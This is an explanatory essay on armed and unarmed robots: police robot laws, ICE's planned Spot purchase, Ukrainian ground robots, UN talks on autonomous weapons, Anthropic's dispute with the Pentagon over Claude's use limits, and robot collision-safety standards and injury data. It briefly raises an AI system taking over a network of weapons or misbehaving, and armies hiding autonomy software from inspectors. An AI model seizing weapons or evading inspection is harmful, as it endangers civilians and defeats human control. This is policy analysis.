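In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and injured nine other people, according to Har and Lauer. He then barricaded himself in a building. The police attached explosives to a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and detonated the explosives.

A ban on buying armed robots would not have prevented the Dallas killing, because Dallas police never bought one. A bomb squad may have both robots and explosives for its ordinary work, and can combine them in an emergency. Only a rule about use covers that case. The Massachusetts bill has such a rule, which would probably have made the killing illegal. It allows armed police robots to destroy property in an emergency but has no exception for attacking a person. There may be a loophole if officers blow up a wall that a suspect is standing behind.

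San Francisco tried to set rules for armed police robots in advance, after a new California law required police forces to list their military-grade equipment and get public approval to use it. In late November 2022, the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots armed with explosives when lives were at stake and no alternative was available. After a fierce public backlash (Gizmodo, 2023), the board voted unanimously within weeks to ban such uses temporarily, according to The Robot Report.

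Without the disclosure law, San Franciscans might never have debated arming police robots. The police could have kept their bomb-disposal robots, said nothing about arming them, and improvised as Dallas did. Disclosure laws give opponents a chance to object before police use a robot to kill someone, though they don't forbid anything by themselves.

### Should police have an emergency exception?

The Dallas shooting offers the clearest argument for an exception. The gunman had already shot many people, and officers who went in after him might have died. If a robot can end such an attack without risking anyone else's life, a law that forbids using it could lead to the death of an officer or bystander. Newsom objected to the California bill for a similar reason, but he had less-lethal force in mind.

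Part of this argument supports unarmed robots just as well. An officer facing a gun may have a second to decide whether to shoot, but a robot's operator can wait, because nobody dies if the suspect shoots the robot. Police can use that time to talk to the suspect through the robot's loudspeaker or to see what he is holding. An armed robot is necessary only if waiting is dangerous, for example because the suspect has hostages or claims to have planted bombs.

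EFF wants a flat ban on armed police robots, one that would cover even the Dallas case. It concedes that using an armed robot may seem reasonable in rare circumstances, but its main fear is that police will start to use them routinely if the law allows any. It cites the precedent of Stingrays, devices that imitate a mobile phone mast to locate phones. Stingrays came from foreign battlefields, entered American policing in the name of fighting terrorism, and eventually helped police catch a man who had stolen $57 worth of food.

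EFF also expects police to make more mistakes with armed robots, because an officer on the scene usually understands the situation better than one watching a screen miles away, and may have more sympathy for the person in front of them. Hackers have taken control of police cameras, and EFF thinks they would inevitably try to do the same with armed robots. EFF worries even more about autonomous armed robots. Face recognition and gunshot detectors already send police after the wrong people, and if such a system controlled a weapon, nobody would be there to notice the error before it fired.

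The Policing Project warns of some of the same dangers but argues that even supporters of armed robots should want them regulated. If police arm a robot without rules and hurt the wrong person, the public may turn against all police robots, including those that search for survivors after a disaster.

There is some reason to doubt that police will use robot bombs routinely. Police can use a Stingray phone tracker without anybody nearby noticing, but an explosion is hard to hide. Experts told Har and Lauer in 2022 that police very rarely used robots to kill, and the ACLU of Florida described Dallas as the only case in the country. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, said that companies had developed specialized claymores (directional mines) to end standoffs, but that police departments did not want them.

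Less-lethal weapons seem more likely to spread into routine policing, as the Stingray did. A drone that sprays an irritant could be cheap, and its operator would not expect to kill anyone, so police would have less reason to save it for extreme cases. They could use it on a crowd at a protest, one of the uses EFF fears most. EFF's argument therefore seems stronger against the exception Newsom wanted than against one for emergencies like Dallas.

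Because such emergencies are rare, a flat ban would also rule out few chances to save lives. The case for a ban therefore depends largely on whether an exception limited to these emergencies would later be expanded.

Massachusetts tried to keep its exceptions narrow by requiring warrants and public reports. Police would need a warrant to send an armed robot onto private property whenever an officer would need one to enter. Officers don't need a warrant in most emergencies, so this rule would offer little protection in the cases that matter most here. Police would also have to file quarterly reports listing every use of an armed robot, including its target and purpose. The reports would show whether police were using the exceptions more often, though they might come months after an event.

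### Robot dogs for immigration enforcement

In August 2026, ICE posted a plan to buy Spot robots. The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* reports from the government's procurement record that ICE expected to spend $1 million to $2 million and listed Fort Benning, an Army base in Georgia, as the place of performance. Spot's list price has been around $75,000, so this would buy 13 to 26 robots, or fewer with accessories and support. The record is a forecast, not a contract, and *ICE explores purchasing robot dogs in enforcement tech push* (Caldwell, 2026) adds that ICE did not guarantee it would place an order.

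ICE says it wants the robots for inspecting dangerous places and assessing hazards, and the procurement record contains no sign that it plans to arm them. If ICE decided to arm them, few of the rules above would stop it. The New York City bill applies only to the city's police. The Massachusetts bill exempts the Defense Department but not the Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, so its text might cover ICE. But states generally cannot dictate how federal officers carry out their lawful duties, so a court might well refuse to enforce the bill against ICE.

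Boston Dynamics' terms would therefore be the main restriction. To enforce them, the company would have to find out that a federal agency had armed one of its robots, possibly on a military base, and then decide whether to punish a customer that has influence over its other government sales. The Next Web noted that Boston Dynamics had not said publicly whether it would accept the order.

Some of ICE's critics worry about what the robots could do without weapons. "The last thing ICE needs is a camera-equipped canine that can open doors," one advocate says in FedScoop's *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts*. ICE officers already carry guns, so an unarmed robot that opened a door and showed them where somebody was hiding could contribute to a shooting. A ban on mounting weapons on robots would not cover this use.

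ICE predicts the opposite. An agency spokesperson told NHPR that a robot lets officers make better-informed decisions and sometimes resolve an incident without sending anyone into danger. That could prevent shootings, for instance if the robot's camera showed that a man was holding a phone rather than a gun. Which effect is larger would depend on when ICE sent the robots in and how officers used the pictures. If ICE goes ahead, Boston Dynamics' terms should require the agency to publish a policy on this before using the robots.

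## Why armies arm robots and what treaty talks have achieved

A universal restriction on arming robots is likely to fail first with states, which have the largest arsenals. Police can enforce it against a hobbyist who straps a rifle to a robot dog, but not against a government. Lawmakers also tend to exempt soldiers from their bans, as the Massachusetts bill does. And an army that gave up armed robots by itself would still have to fight armies that hadn't.

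### Drones and ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine reports that its ground robots completed 7,511 missions in January 2026 and a record 31,398 in October (The Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, 2026). Small Russian attack drones have made roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, so most of these missions are supply runs. Others involve strikes, minelaying or launching drones. The total shows how much the army relies on robots, but it is a poor measure of how often they shoot. Units also earn points towards new equipment for each successful mission, which gives them a reason to log as many as they can.

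Reports differ on how many ground robots Ukraine is buying. *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026) cites ministry figures showing contracts for more than 22,000 by late August, while News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026) gives 25,000 for the first half of the year alone. The two counts may cover different things, but either would be a large increase on 2025.

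Some of these robots fight. News Anyway describes vehicles that carry missiles and mortars, and reports that President Zelenskyy said in April that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry. In May, Ukrainian National Guard troops reportedly cleared a fortified position near Kupiansk the same way. These accounts come from the Ukrainian side, which has an interest in advertising its successes.

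Russia uses ground robots too, though it is hard to say how many. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence claims that drones struck more than 3,000 Russian unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) from January to mid-September 2026 (*More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones*, 2026). Vivdych's *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (2026) reports that the claimed total for the year had passed 4,000 by late November, but it also gives the Ukrainian General Staff's tally since 2022 as only 3,213. Both counts are rough, and they may differ because one includes every hit and the other only confirmed losses.

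Most of these machines seem to have a person at the controls. Activists say that drones that can strike on their own have appeared in some conflicts but that no army has deployed them widely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists have every reason to stress the danger, so their view that such drones are still uncommon is fairly credible. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) mentions that armies have also used "AI-assisted" weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, but that phrase could cover software that only suggests a target to a human gunner.

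The ground robots in the Ukrainian figures are vehicles, not humanoids. A humanoid might be useful inside a building, where there are stairs and door handles, but a low vehicle is steadier under a heavy load and harder to see in a field.

### Saving soldiers, and making war easier to start

The most persuasive reason to use robots in war is that they can take a soldier's place in danger. Ukraine's military intelligence service claims that one special operations unit used ground robots to rescue 45 troops and deliver more than 41 tonnes of supplies in the summer of 2026, according to LondonLovesBusiness' *The machines taking the bullets* (2026). The unit did not disclose how many robots it used or lost.

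An army that refused to arm its robots could keep nearly all the benefit of those rescues, because a robot doesn't need a gun to carry a wounded man. The argument for arming robots rests on assaults and guard duty, where the army would otherwise put a soldier with a rifle in the same spot.

Critics reply that leaders will start more wars if fewer of their own soldiers die in them. The extra wars could cancel the benefit. As an invented example, suppose a typical war kills 10,000 of a country's own soldiers and 20,000 other people, and that armed robots prevent 80% of the deaths among its own soldiers. Each war then kills 22,000 people instead of 30,000. Total deaths would still rise if wars became more than about 36% more frequent, but the country's own losses would not return to their old level until wars were five times as frequent. A government that counted only its own dead could therefore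 consider the robots a success even though they had increased the total number of deaths.

Nobody has good evidence on how much more frequent wars would become. The objection is also weak when applied to a country under invasion, since it didn't choose the war. Ukraine's robots probably save lives on its own side without making Ukraine more likely to attack another country. But invaders can get the same technology, and regulators who wanted export rules to distinguish defenders from invaders would have to predict which countries will attack others.

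### Precision and repeated mistakes

Armies also hope AI will let them find and hit targets faster and more accurately. A machine doesn't get tired or frightened, and a more accurate weapon should kill fewer bystanders. These benefits are plausible for some tasks, such as recognizing a tank in an open field.

However, an average error rate doesn't show whether mistakes happen all at once. Mistakes by 500 human gunners are mostly unrelated, but whatever confuses one of 500 drones running the same software will probably confuse them all. Suppose human crews choose the wrong target in 2% of strikes. The software makes no mistakes for 99 days, but on the hundredth, when snow covers the ground, it mistakes every tractor for a rocket launcher and attacks nothing else. At 1,000 strikes a day, the crews make 2,000 mistakes over the hundred days, and the software makes 1,000, all on the last day.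 Although the software makes half as many mistakes, the other side might take that day's strikes for a deliberate massacre and retaliate.

Engineers can also correct a shared fault everywhere with one update, which is much quicker than retraining 500 gunners. That helps only if somebody notices the mistakes quickly. The operator of a remotely controlled drone may see the tractor, but perhaps nobody is watching when the drone is autonomous.

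The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, when, or where. It is hard to see how that person could weigh the harm to civilians in a street they don't know the weapon will attack.

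The same ignorance makes it unclear who is responsible when such a weapon kills the wrong people. The commander can blame the software that chose the target, while the programmer can blame the commander for releasing the weapon in a crowded area. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) lists accountability, danger to civilians and escalation among opponents' main worries. A government could decree, for instance, that the commander who activates the weapon is responsible for everything it does. That might make commanders more careful, but it would be harsh to punish them for a software fault that no test had revealed.

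### Fear of rivals

A government that accepts all these objections may still arm its robots because it expects its enemies to arm theirs. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, called this a "prisoner's dilemma" (Newswav, *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*). In such a dilemma, each side does better by arming, no matter what the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had armed.

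If the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, good intentions won't fix it, and a treaty would have to punish whoever cheats. But some countries may be in an easier position because they prefer mutual restraint to being the only one with armed robots. Suppose such a country values mutual restraint at 4, being the only one with armed robots at 3, both sides having them at 2, and being the only one without them at 0. If it thinks its rival will show restraint with probability *p*, it can expect 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from arming. Restraint is better only if *p* is above two thirds, so even a country that prefers a world without armed robots will arm unless it is fairly confident that its rival won't.

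Confidence of that kind usually comes from inspections or a long record of keeping agreements. Russia and Ukraine have neither, and the United States and China have little of either. Newswav reports that the US and China declined to sign a recent declaration on military AI, which probably made other countries more hesitant.

### Could autonomous weapons cause a catastrophe?

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI. In his 2020 essay, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, he argued that cheap autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction and could make war between major powers more likely. He also thought that how governments handled these weapons would set a precedent for governing more powerful AI.

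Autonomous weapons raise fears of mass destruction because a few people could operate many of them. Suppose a government wants to use 10,000 small drones to kill the members of an ethnic minority in one city. If each pilot can fly ten drones in turn, the government needs 1,000 pilots, any of whom might refuse or warn the victims. With autonomous drones, a few dozen technicians might be enough. Nuclear missiles already let a small number of people destroy a city, but only nine countries have them, and small drones are far cheaper. The UN human rights office has warned that, without a ban, armed groups and criminal organizations could increasingly get hold of autonomous weapons that target people.

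Kyle Bogosian argued against opposing autonomous weapons in *On AI Weapons* (2019). He thought the usual objections did not show that such weapons would make war worse on balance, and he counted it as a benefit that they could spare soldiers.

Bogosian's argument seems strongest for weapons that attack military equipment. A machine that destroys only tanks is not much use for a massacre, and it may well save lives. The argument seems weaker for cheap weapons that hunt people, because the damage from one bad government or one stolen shipment could outweigh the benefit of saving many soldiers' lives. Aguirre's point about precedent depends on what governments agree to. A strict treaty would be a useful model for governing AI, but if the main military powers ignored a treaty, they might conclude that they could ignore the next one too.

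All of this concerns autonomy more than weapons. Restricting weapons on military robots would also cover remotely operated ones, which still need a person to order each attack. Banning only autonomous armed robots would give up less military advantage and still address most of what Aguirre fears, including an AI system taking over a network of weapons. However, compliance would be harder to verify.

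### What an inspector can see

A tracked vehicle with a flat deck, a camera, a radio and a computer could go from unarmed robot to autonomous weapon in three days. On the first day, it carries crates of food. On the second, a mechanic bolts a machine gun to the deck and connects it to the computer, making the vehicle a remotely operated weapon that a soldier aims and fires from a few kilometres away. On the third, an engineer installs a program that recognizes people in the camera image and fires without waiting for the soldier.

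An inspector could spot a gun mounted on a robot, but only until someone unbolted it. Developers in Ukraine increasingly design ground robots so that their equipment can be swapped. News Anyway says they treat each vehicle as a "universal carrier" rather than a tool for one job. A treaty that banned every vehicle able to carry a gun would also ban the ones that evacuate the wounded. If it banned only the guns, an army could still arm its whole fleet soon after inspectors left.

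Wednesday's change would be invisible from the outside. The gun and camera would be the same, and so would the radio, since an autonomous robot may still need one to send back pictures. The only difference might be whether the program waits for a person to approve each shot. To detect that, inspectors would have to read the software, confirm that the vehicle runs the version they read, and make sure nobody replaces it afterwards. Few armies would show an adversary the code that controls their weapons, partly because it would reveal how to deceive them.

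Some designs would be ambiguous even with full access. Suppose a drone normally waits for its operator's approval but attacks on its own if jamming cuts the radio link. Its owner could truthfully say that a human controls it in ordinary use, but an enemy who jams the signal would face an autonomous weapon.

As Anews points out, public information often doesn't show how much a human was involved in a particular attack. A video of a drone hitting a truck looks the same whether a pilot or a program chose the truck.

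A treaty could still give inspectors something to check by requiring armies to keep a tamper-resistant record of every human approval and hand it over after a suspicious attack. An army could refuse, but the refusal would itself be informative. Whistleblowers and captured weapons would also expose some violations, and investigators could examine a crashed drone's software unless it had erased itself. Such evidence might embarrass a government that cares about its reputation, but it would hardly bring a nervous rival to the two-thirds confidence in the example above.

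### The Geneva conference

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and at their 2021 review conference they agreed only to keep talking.

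Most governments want to go further. In October 2026, 163 states voted at the UN General Assembly for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China was among nine countries that abstained. The vote took place in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, according to the Red Cross statement quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

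The treaty's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia objected to the presence of observers such as the European Union and campaign groups, and delegates could not adopt an agenda on the first day. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The US preferred a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

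The delegates agreed to give a group of government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument. The experts will also recommend its legal force, and a binding protocol remains possible. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could view it less favorably.

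This is a little more than countries agreed in 2021, because the experts must now produce a text by a deadline. They can build on an earlier round of expert talks, which reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument. But the convention still makes decisions by consensus, so the countries that blocked a binding mandate in 2026 can presumably block a binding protocol in 2028. Whether they will want to probably depends more on the wars of the next two years than on how the text is drafted.

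Some campaigners and former military officers want a separate process in which no country has a veto. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997. Most countries joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could have stronger rules, and it might discourage companies and banks in member countries from supporting such weapons elsewhere, but it would probably not bind the armies most likely to use them.

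Even the strictest rules under discussion would still let armies arm robots. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. An army could comply and still keep every remotely operated gun and missile it mounts on robots today.

### When a supplier withholds the software

If governments won't restrict themselves, their suppliers might try to restrict them. Robot makers tried this with hardware in their 2022 pledge, and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has tried it with software.

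Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Its terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that summarizes a court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused such a term in February. In March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

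Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the military should make operational decisions and that his exceptions concern only broad areas of use. He argues that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. That objection may no longer apply if the systems improve. The Pentagon holds that private companies should not be able to constrain military action. This position has some merit, since voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, though the same principle would let a government demand any lawful product from anyone on its own terms.

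The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon used two different laws. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked one designation in March. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. In August she ruled that designation "illegal and baseless", according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. In October, Anthropic asked that court to rehear the case.

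The appeals court's reasoning depends on a difference between software and hardware. A robot dog can't easily detect a rifle bolted to its back, but an AI model can refuse a request that it recognizes as forbidden. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block work that the contract allowed. It had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the legal question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A model's ability to refuse requests therefore makes a software restriction easier to enforce, but also makes an army unwilling to depend on the supplier.

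The ruling lets the Pentagon stop using Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it doesn't force Anthropic to supply Claude for autonomous weapons. Anthropic has so far kept its restriction, which its executives say could cost the company billions of dollars, and other suppliers will have noticed this.

Anthropic's refusal may do little to hold back autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can look for another supplier with fewer conditions, and some autonomous weapons don't use AI at all. A missile that homes in on any radar signal of a certain type needs only a sensor and a fairly simple program. The refusal would matter more if every company with a comparable model also refused, but any of them could then win the contract by giving in first.

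## How robots without weapons injure people

A robot without a weapon can still kill someone through its mass, speed and motor force. A rule against arming robots would not have prevented the first robot-related death in the United States, which happened in 1979 at a car plant when a robot arm that fetched parts struck a worker. Layne (2023) mentions in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* that the arm kept working and that nobody found the worker for another half hour.

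### Being struck, crushed or fallen on

When a robot strikes someone standing in an open space, it pushes the person's body back. The contact usually lasts a fraction of a second, and the force falls once the person is moving as fast as the robot. The injury depends mostly on the robot's speed and on whether it hits with a flat surface or an edge.

If a robot pushes a person against a wall, the person can't move away, and the motors can keep pushing until something stops them. Even a very slow robot can crush a chest this way. Engineers call this quasi-static contact, as opposed to transient contact, in which the person can move away. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots compares quasi-static contact to clamping and transient contact to "a bump or knock", which people tolerate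 much better.

A robot strong enough to do useful work is often strong enough to cause crushing injuries. To hold a 10-kilogram shopping bag at arm's length, one metre from its shoulder, a household robot needs a shoulder motor that can supply about 98 newton-metres of torque, plus more to support the arm itself. If somebody's hand gets caught 20 centimetres from the shoulder, 98 newton-metres can press on it with 490 newtons, roughly the weight of a 50-kilogram person. A weaker motor would be safer but couldn't hold the bag at arm's length.

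A falling robot can strike a person and then pin them to the floor. Gravity supplies the force, so this can happen with the motors off.

### A formula for a safe speed

The best-known limits on contact come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Most of its requirements are now in ISO 10218-2:2025, the safety standard for industrial robot applications. BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British edition, puts the contact limits in an "informative" annex, so they are guidance and not requirements in themselves. They still have some influence in Europe, where a manufacturer who follows the new standard has been legally presumed since 7 September 2026 to meet the safety requirements it covers, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*.

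The 2016 specification treats the part of the body that the robot hits as a spring. Pressing a spring of stiffness *k* with a force *F* stores an energy of *F*²/2*k*. As Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, explain, the specification assumes that all the kinetic energy of the collision goes into this spring:

E = ½μv² = F²/2k

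Here *E* is the energy transferred to the person, in joules, and *v* is the speed at which the robot and the person approach each other, in metres per second. *F* is the largest permitted force on that part of the body, in newtons, and *k* is its stiffness, in newtons per metre. The reduced mass μ, in kilograms, combines the two colliding masses:

μ = (1/m_H + 1/m_R)⁻¹

The effective mass of the body part is m_H. The robot's effective mass, m_R, is half the mass of its moving parts plus the mass of its payload, including any tool. Solving the energy equation for speed gives the fastest the robot may move:

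v = F/√(μk)

ISO/TS 15066 limits the force on a trapped chest to 140 N but allows 280 N for a brief knock. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the 140 N limit, along with an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m for the chest. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) describes the same limits for the back of the hand, with 280 N allowed in the first half-second of contact and 140 N after that.

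If the robot's effective mass is 20 kg, then μ is 13.3 kg and the permitted speed is 280/√(13.3 × 25,000), or about 0.485 metres per second, about a third of the speed of a robot walking at 1.5 metres per second. At the permitted speed, the collision transfers about 1.6 joules, which is the energy of a one-kilogram bag of sugar after falling 16 centimetres and about 1/300 of the energy of a pistol bullet.

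The limits are this low because they are based on pain thresholds. A robot that slightly exceeds them would probably bruise somebody, but breaking an adult's ribs usually takes far more force. Some of the data behind contact limits come from volunteers. Between 2015 and 2019, Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, tested how more than 100 people responded to pendulum impacts and pinching, and used the results to calculate limits for 29 parts of the body. Researchers can't ethically continue such tests until a bone breaks, so they need other methods to find out what speed is dangerous.

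The formula covers only the collision. A robot that moves toward someone at one centimetre per second is within the speed limit, but it can still crush them after contact if nothing limits its motors. Force limits address this danger. The new standard also has pressure limits, which IBF Solutions considers particularly important for sharp edges. A force that only pushes someone when the robot applies it with a padded forearm can cut them when the robot applies it with a knife.

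### What the limit costs

Speed limits of this kind make robots much less productive. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) calculates permitted speeds for two robot arms carrying nothing. If the robot could clamp a person, the limit is 0.13 metres per second for the Universal Robots arm and 0.16 for the KUKA arm. These limits double to 0.26 and 0.32 if it could not. An arm that could otherwise move parts at one metre per second would take about four times as long at 0.26.

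A heavier payload also lowers the robot's permitted speed. In the chest example, another 10 kg of payload would raise m_R to 30 kg and lower the permitted speed from 0.485 to 0.43 metres per second. Each added kilogram lowers the speed by less as the robot gets heavier, because μ can never exceed the 40 kg of the chest. Even a robot of unlimited mass could move at 0.28 metres per second under the formula. But if the person can't move away, μ is the robot's effective mass, and doubling that mass cuts the permitted speed by about 30%.

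A robot's safe speed can depend more on the most vulnerable body part within its reach than on its payload. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi's table gives the face a force limit of 65 N, an effective mass of 4.4 kg and a stiffness of 75,000 N/m. At those values, a 20-kilogram robot can move at only about 0.125 metres per second. A factory can allow higher speeds by arranging the work so that the arm never reaches head height, but this doesn't work for a household robot when a child is sitting on the floor.

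Many robotics researchers think the standard calculation is too cautious. Benzi and colleagues call the speed limit "severely conservative" for two reasons. The calculation uses half the mass of the moving parts regardless of the robot's pose or the direction of the blow, although a flick of the wrist puts much less mass behind a collision than a swing of the whole arm. The specification also assumes a perfectly inelastic collision, in which nothing rebounds, but most real contacts are partly elastic. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes the arm behave as if it were lighter, which would let it move faster within the same safety limit.

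These objections are reasonable for a factory whose engineers know the arm's exact mass and its task. They seem weaker for a home, where the robot may pick up an unfamiliar object and hit someone in an unexpected place. There, a safety margin that looks wasteful on average may be necessary to protect people in the worst collision.

Safety rules are also weakest in the home. According to BSI, ISO 10218-2 does not cover consumer products, service robots in public places, or law enforcement and military uses. The standard assumes that the people near the robot are working adults. Changing m_H in the formula from 40 kg to 10 kg to represent a child, with the same force limit and stiffness, would raise the permitted speed from 0.485 to about 0.69 metres per second, because a lighter body moves away more easily. A sensible rule for children would therefore also need a lower force limit.

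ISO has also drafted a report on contact limits for machinery in general, *Safety of machinery* (2025). It covers the body only up to the shoulders, and ISO sent it back to the committee instead of publishing it.

Where a force limit does apply, it has an advantage over a weapon restriction because it works regardless of why the robot hits someone. A robot too light and weak to break a bone with its bare arm can't do so by accident or under the control of a hacker or a misbehaving AI system. This protection depends on the limit being physical, or at least on nobody being able to switch it off.

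### Crash-test dummies

Robotics researchers have used methods from car safety to study what happens above the pain threshold. *Requirements for Safe Robots*, by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, describes experiments in which a German lightweight robot arm struck a crash-test dummy at the test centre of the German automobile club ADAC. The researchers then evaluated several industrial robots of different weights. They estimated injury partly with the Head Injury Criterion, a car-safety score based on how sharply the head accelerates and for how long.

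Blunt blows to a head that was free to move were less dangerous than many people had assumed. At speeds up to about 2 metres per second, head injury scores stayed well below the level that indicates serious injury. Once the robot was above a certain weight, extra weight made little difference.

The reduced mass, μ, explains why, since it barely increases once the robot is much heavier than the head. With a 4.4 kg head, μ is 3.6 kg for a robot with an effective mass of 20 kg and about 4.4 kg for one of 500 kg. The second robot is 25 times as heavy, but at the same speed the collision delivers only about a fifth more energy to the head.

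A person with a wall behind them is in much more danger, and Haddadin and colleagues found that even a light robot could seriously injure someone by clamping them. Their reassuring result also covered only blunt surfaces and the serious injuries that the score measures. Robots at these speeds could still break the thin bones of the face. A dummy built to represent an adult man in a car crash is also a poor model for a frail person who falls after the blow and breaks a hip.

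### Deaths and injuries at work

Layne searched US records of fatal work injuries from 1992 to 2017 for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then checked each case by hand. He found 41 deaths, or between one and two a year. In 25 of them, running machinery caught or compressed the victim. Another five people died when an object or piece of equipment struck them, and six died in transport incidents, mostly pedestrians hit by vehicles. The other five deaths had other causes.

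In 34 of the 41 cases the robot was stationary. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance, often while somebody was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. One worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again and crushed them. Another had climbed on top of a robot to look for tools when the moulding machine began its cycle. These workers had gone past the barriers around a machine that still had power, or had come within its reach. For such work, Layne recommends fences, complete power shutdowns and locks that keep anyone from turning the power back on.

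The true number of deaths is probably higher, as Layne acknowledges, because some reports may describe a robot without using any of his search words. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* reports that an earlier count by the same government institute found 61 deaths in a shorter period, 1992 to 2015. The two counts may have used different definitions of a robot. Both figures are small, but neither is a rate, because nobody recorded how many hours people spent near robots.

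*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved only medical care or at most a week off work. Cuts and bruises were the most common diagnoses. Six claims were for permanent total disability and one was for a death.

An object or piece of equipment struck the worker in 301 of the Ohio claims and caught or compressed them in 144. In Layne's data on deaths, five people were struck and 25 were caught. The two datasets cover different places and years, but together they suggest that robots strike people more often than they trap them, and that people are far more likely to die when trapped.

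Some of the 1,076 Ohio claims have little to do with a robot's movements. In 222 cases the worker had strained a muscle or had a similar injury, for example from lifting parts, and in 202 the robot had no power at the time. Counting every claim as a robot attack or collision would exaggerate the danger.

Other records also suggest that hands and fingers need more protection. Sanders and colleagues, in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, analysed 77 severe accidents in the United States from 2015 to 2022. They called for systems that detect individual limbs and for measures that act after contact to prevent finger amputations. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, more than 95% of them in manufacturing.

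Factories may be getting safer. Ohio's robot-related claims fell by 51% over the two decades, even though employers were installing more robots. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards and better technology contributed. Layne found no similar fall in deaths, which stayed at seven to nine in each period of five or six years, but if the number of robots grew a great deal, the risk of death from each robot still fell.

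These numbers are a poor guide to the risk from a robot in a kitchen. Factory robots are often much stronger than home robots, so on strength alone a home is likely to be safer. But factories also have fences, training and technicians to prevent accidents, and homes may have small children and pets. All the deaths Layne describes in detail were accidents, so his study also can't show what someone might do with a robot deliberately.

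### Self-driving cars

A self-driving car is the most dangerous unarmed robot most people will meet. A two-tonne car at 40 kilometres per hour carries about 120,000 joules, roughly 250 times the energy of the pistol bullet, although it spreads the blow over much more of the body. The contact formula would be useless for cars because its chest limit would hold them to about 0.28 metres per second, or one kilometre per hour. Their safety therefore depends almost entirely on not hitting anyone.

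In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. The safety driver, whose job was to take over, had been looking at a phone. Both the software and the driver had enough time to prevent the death.

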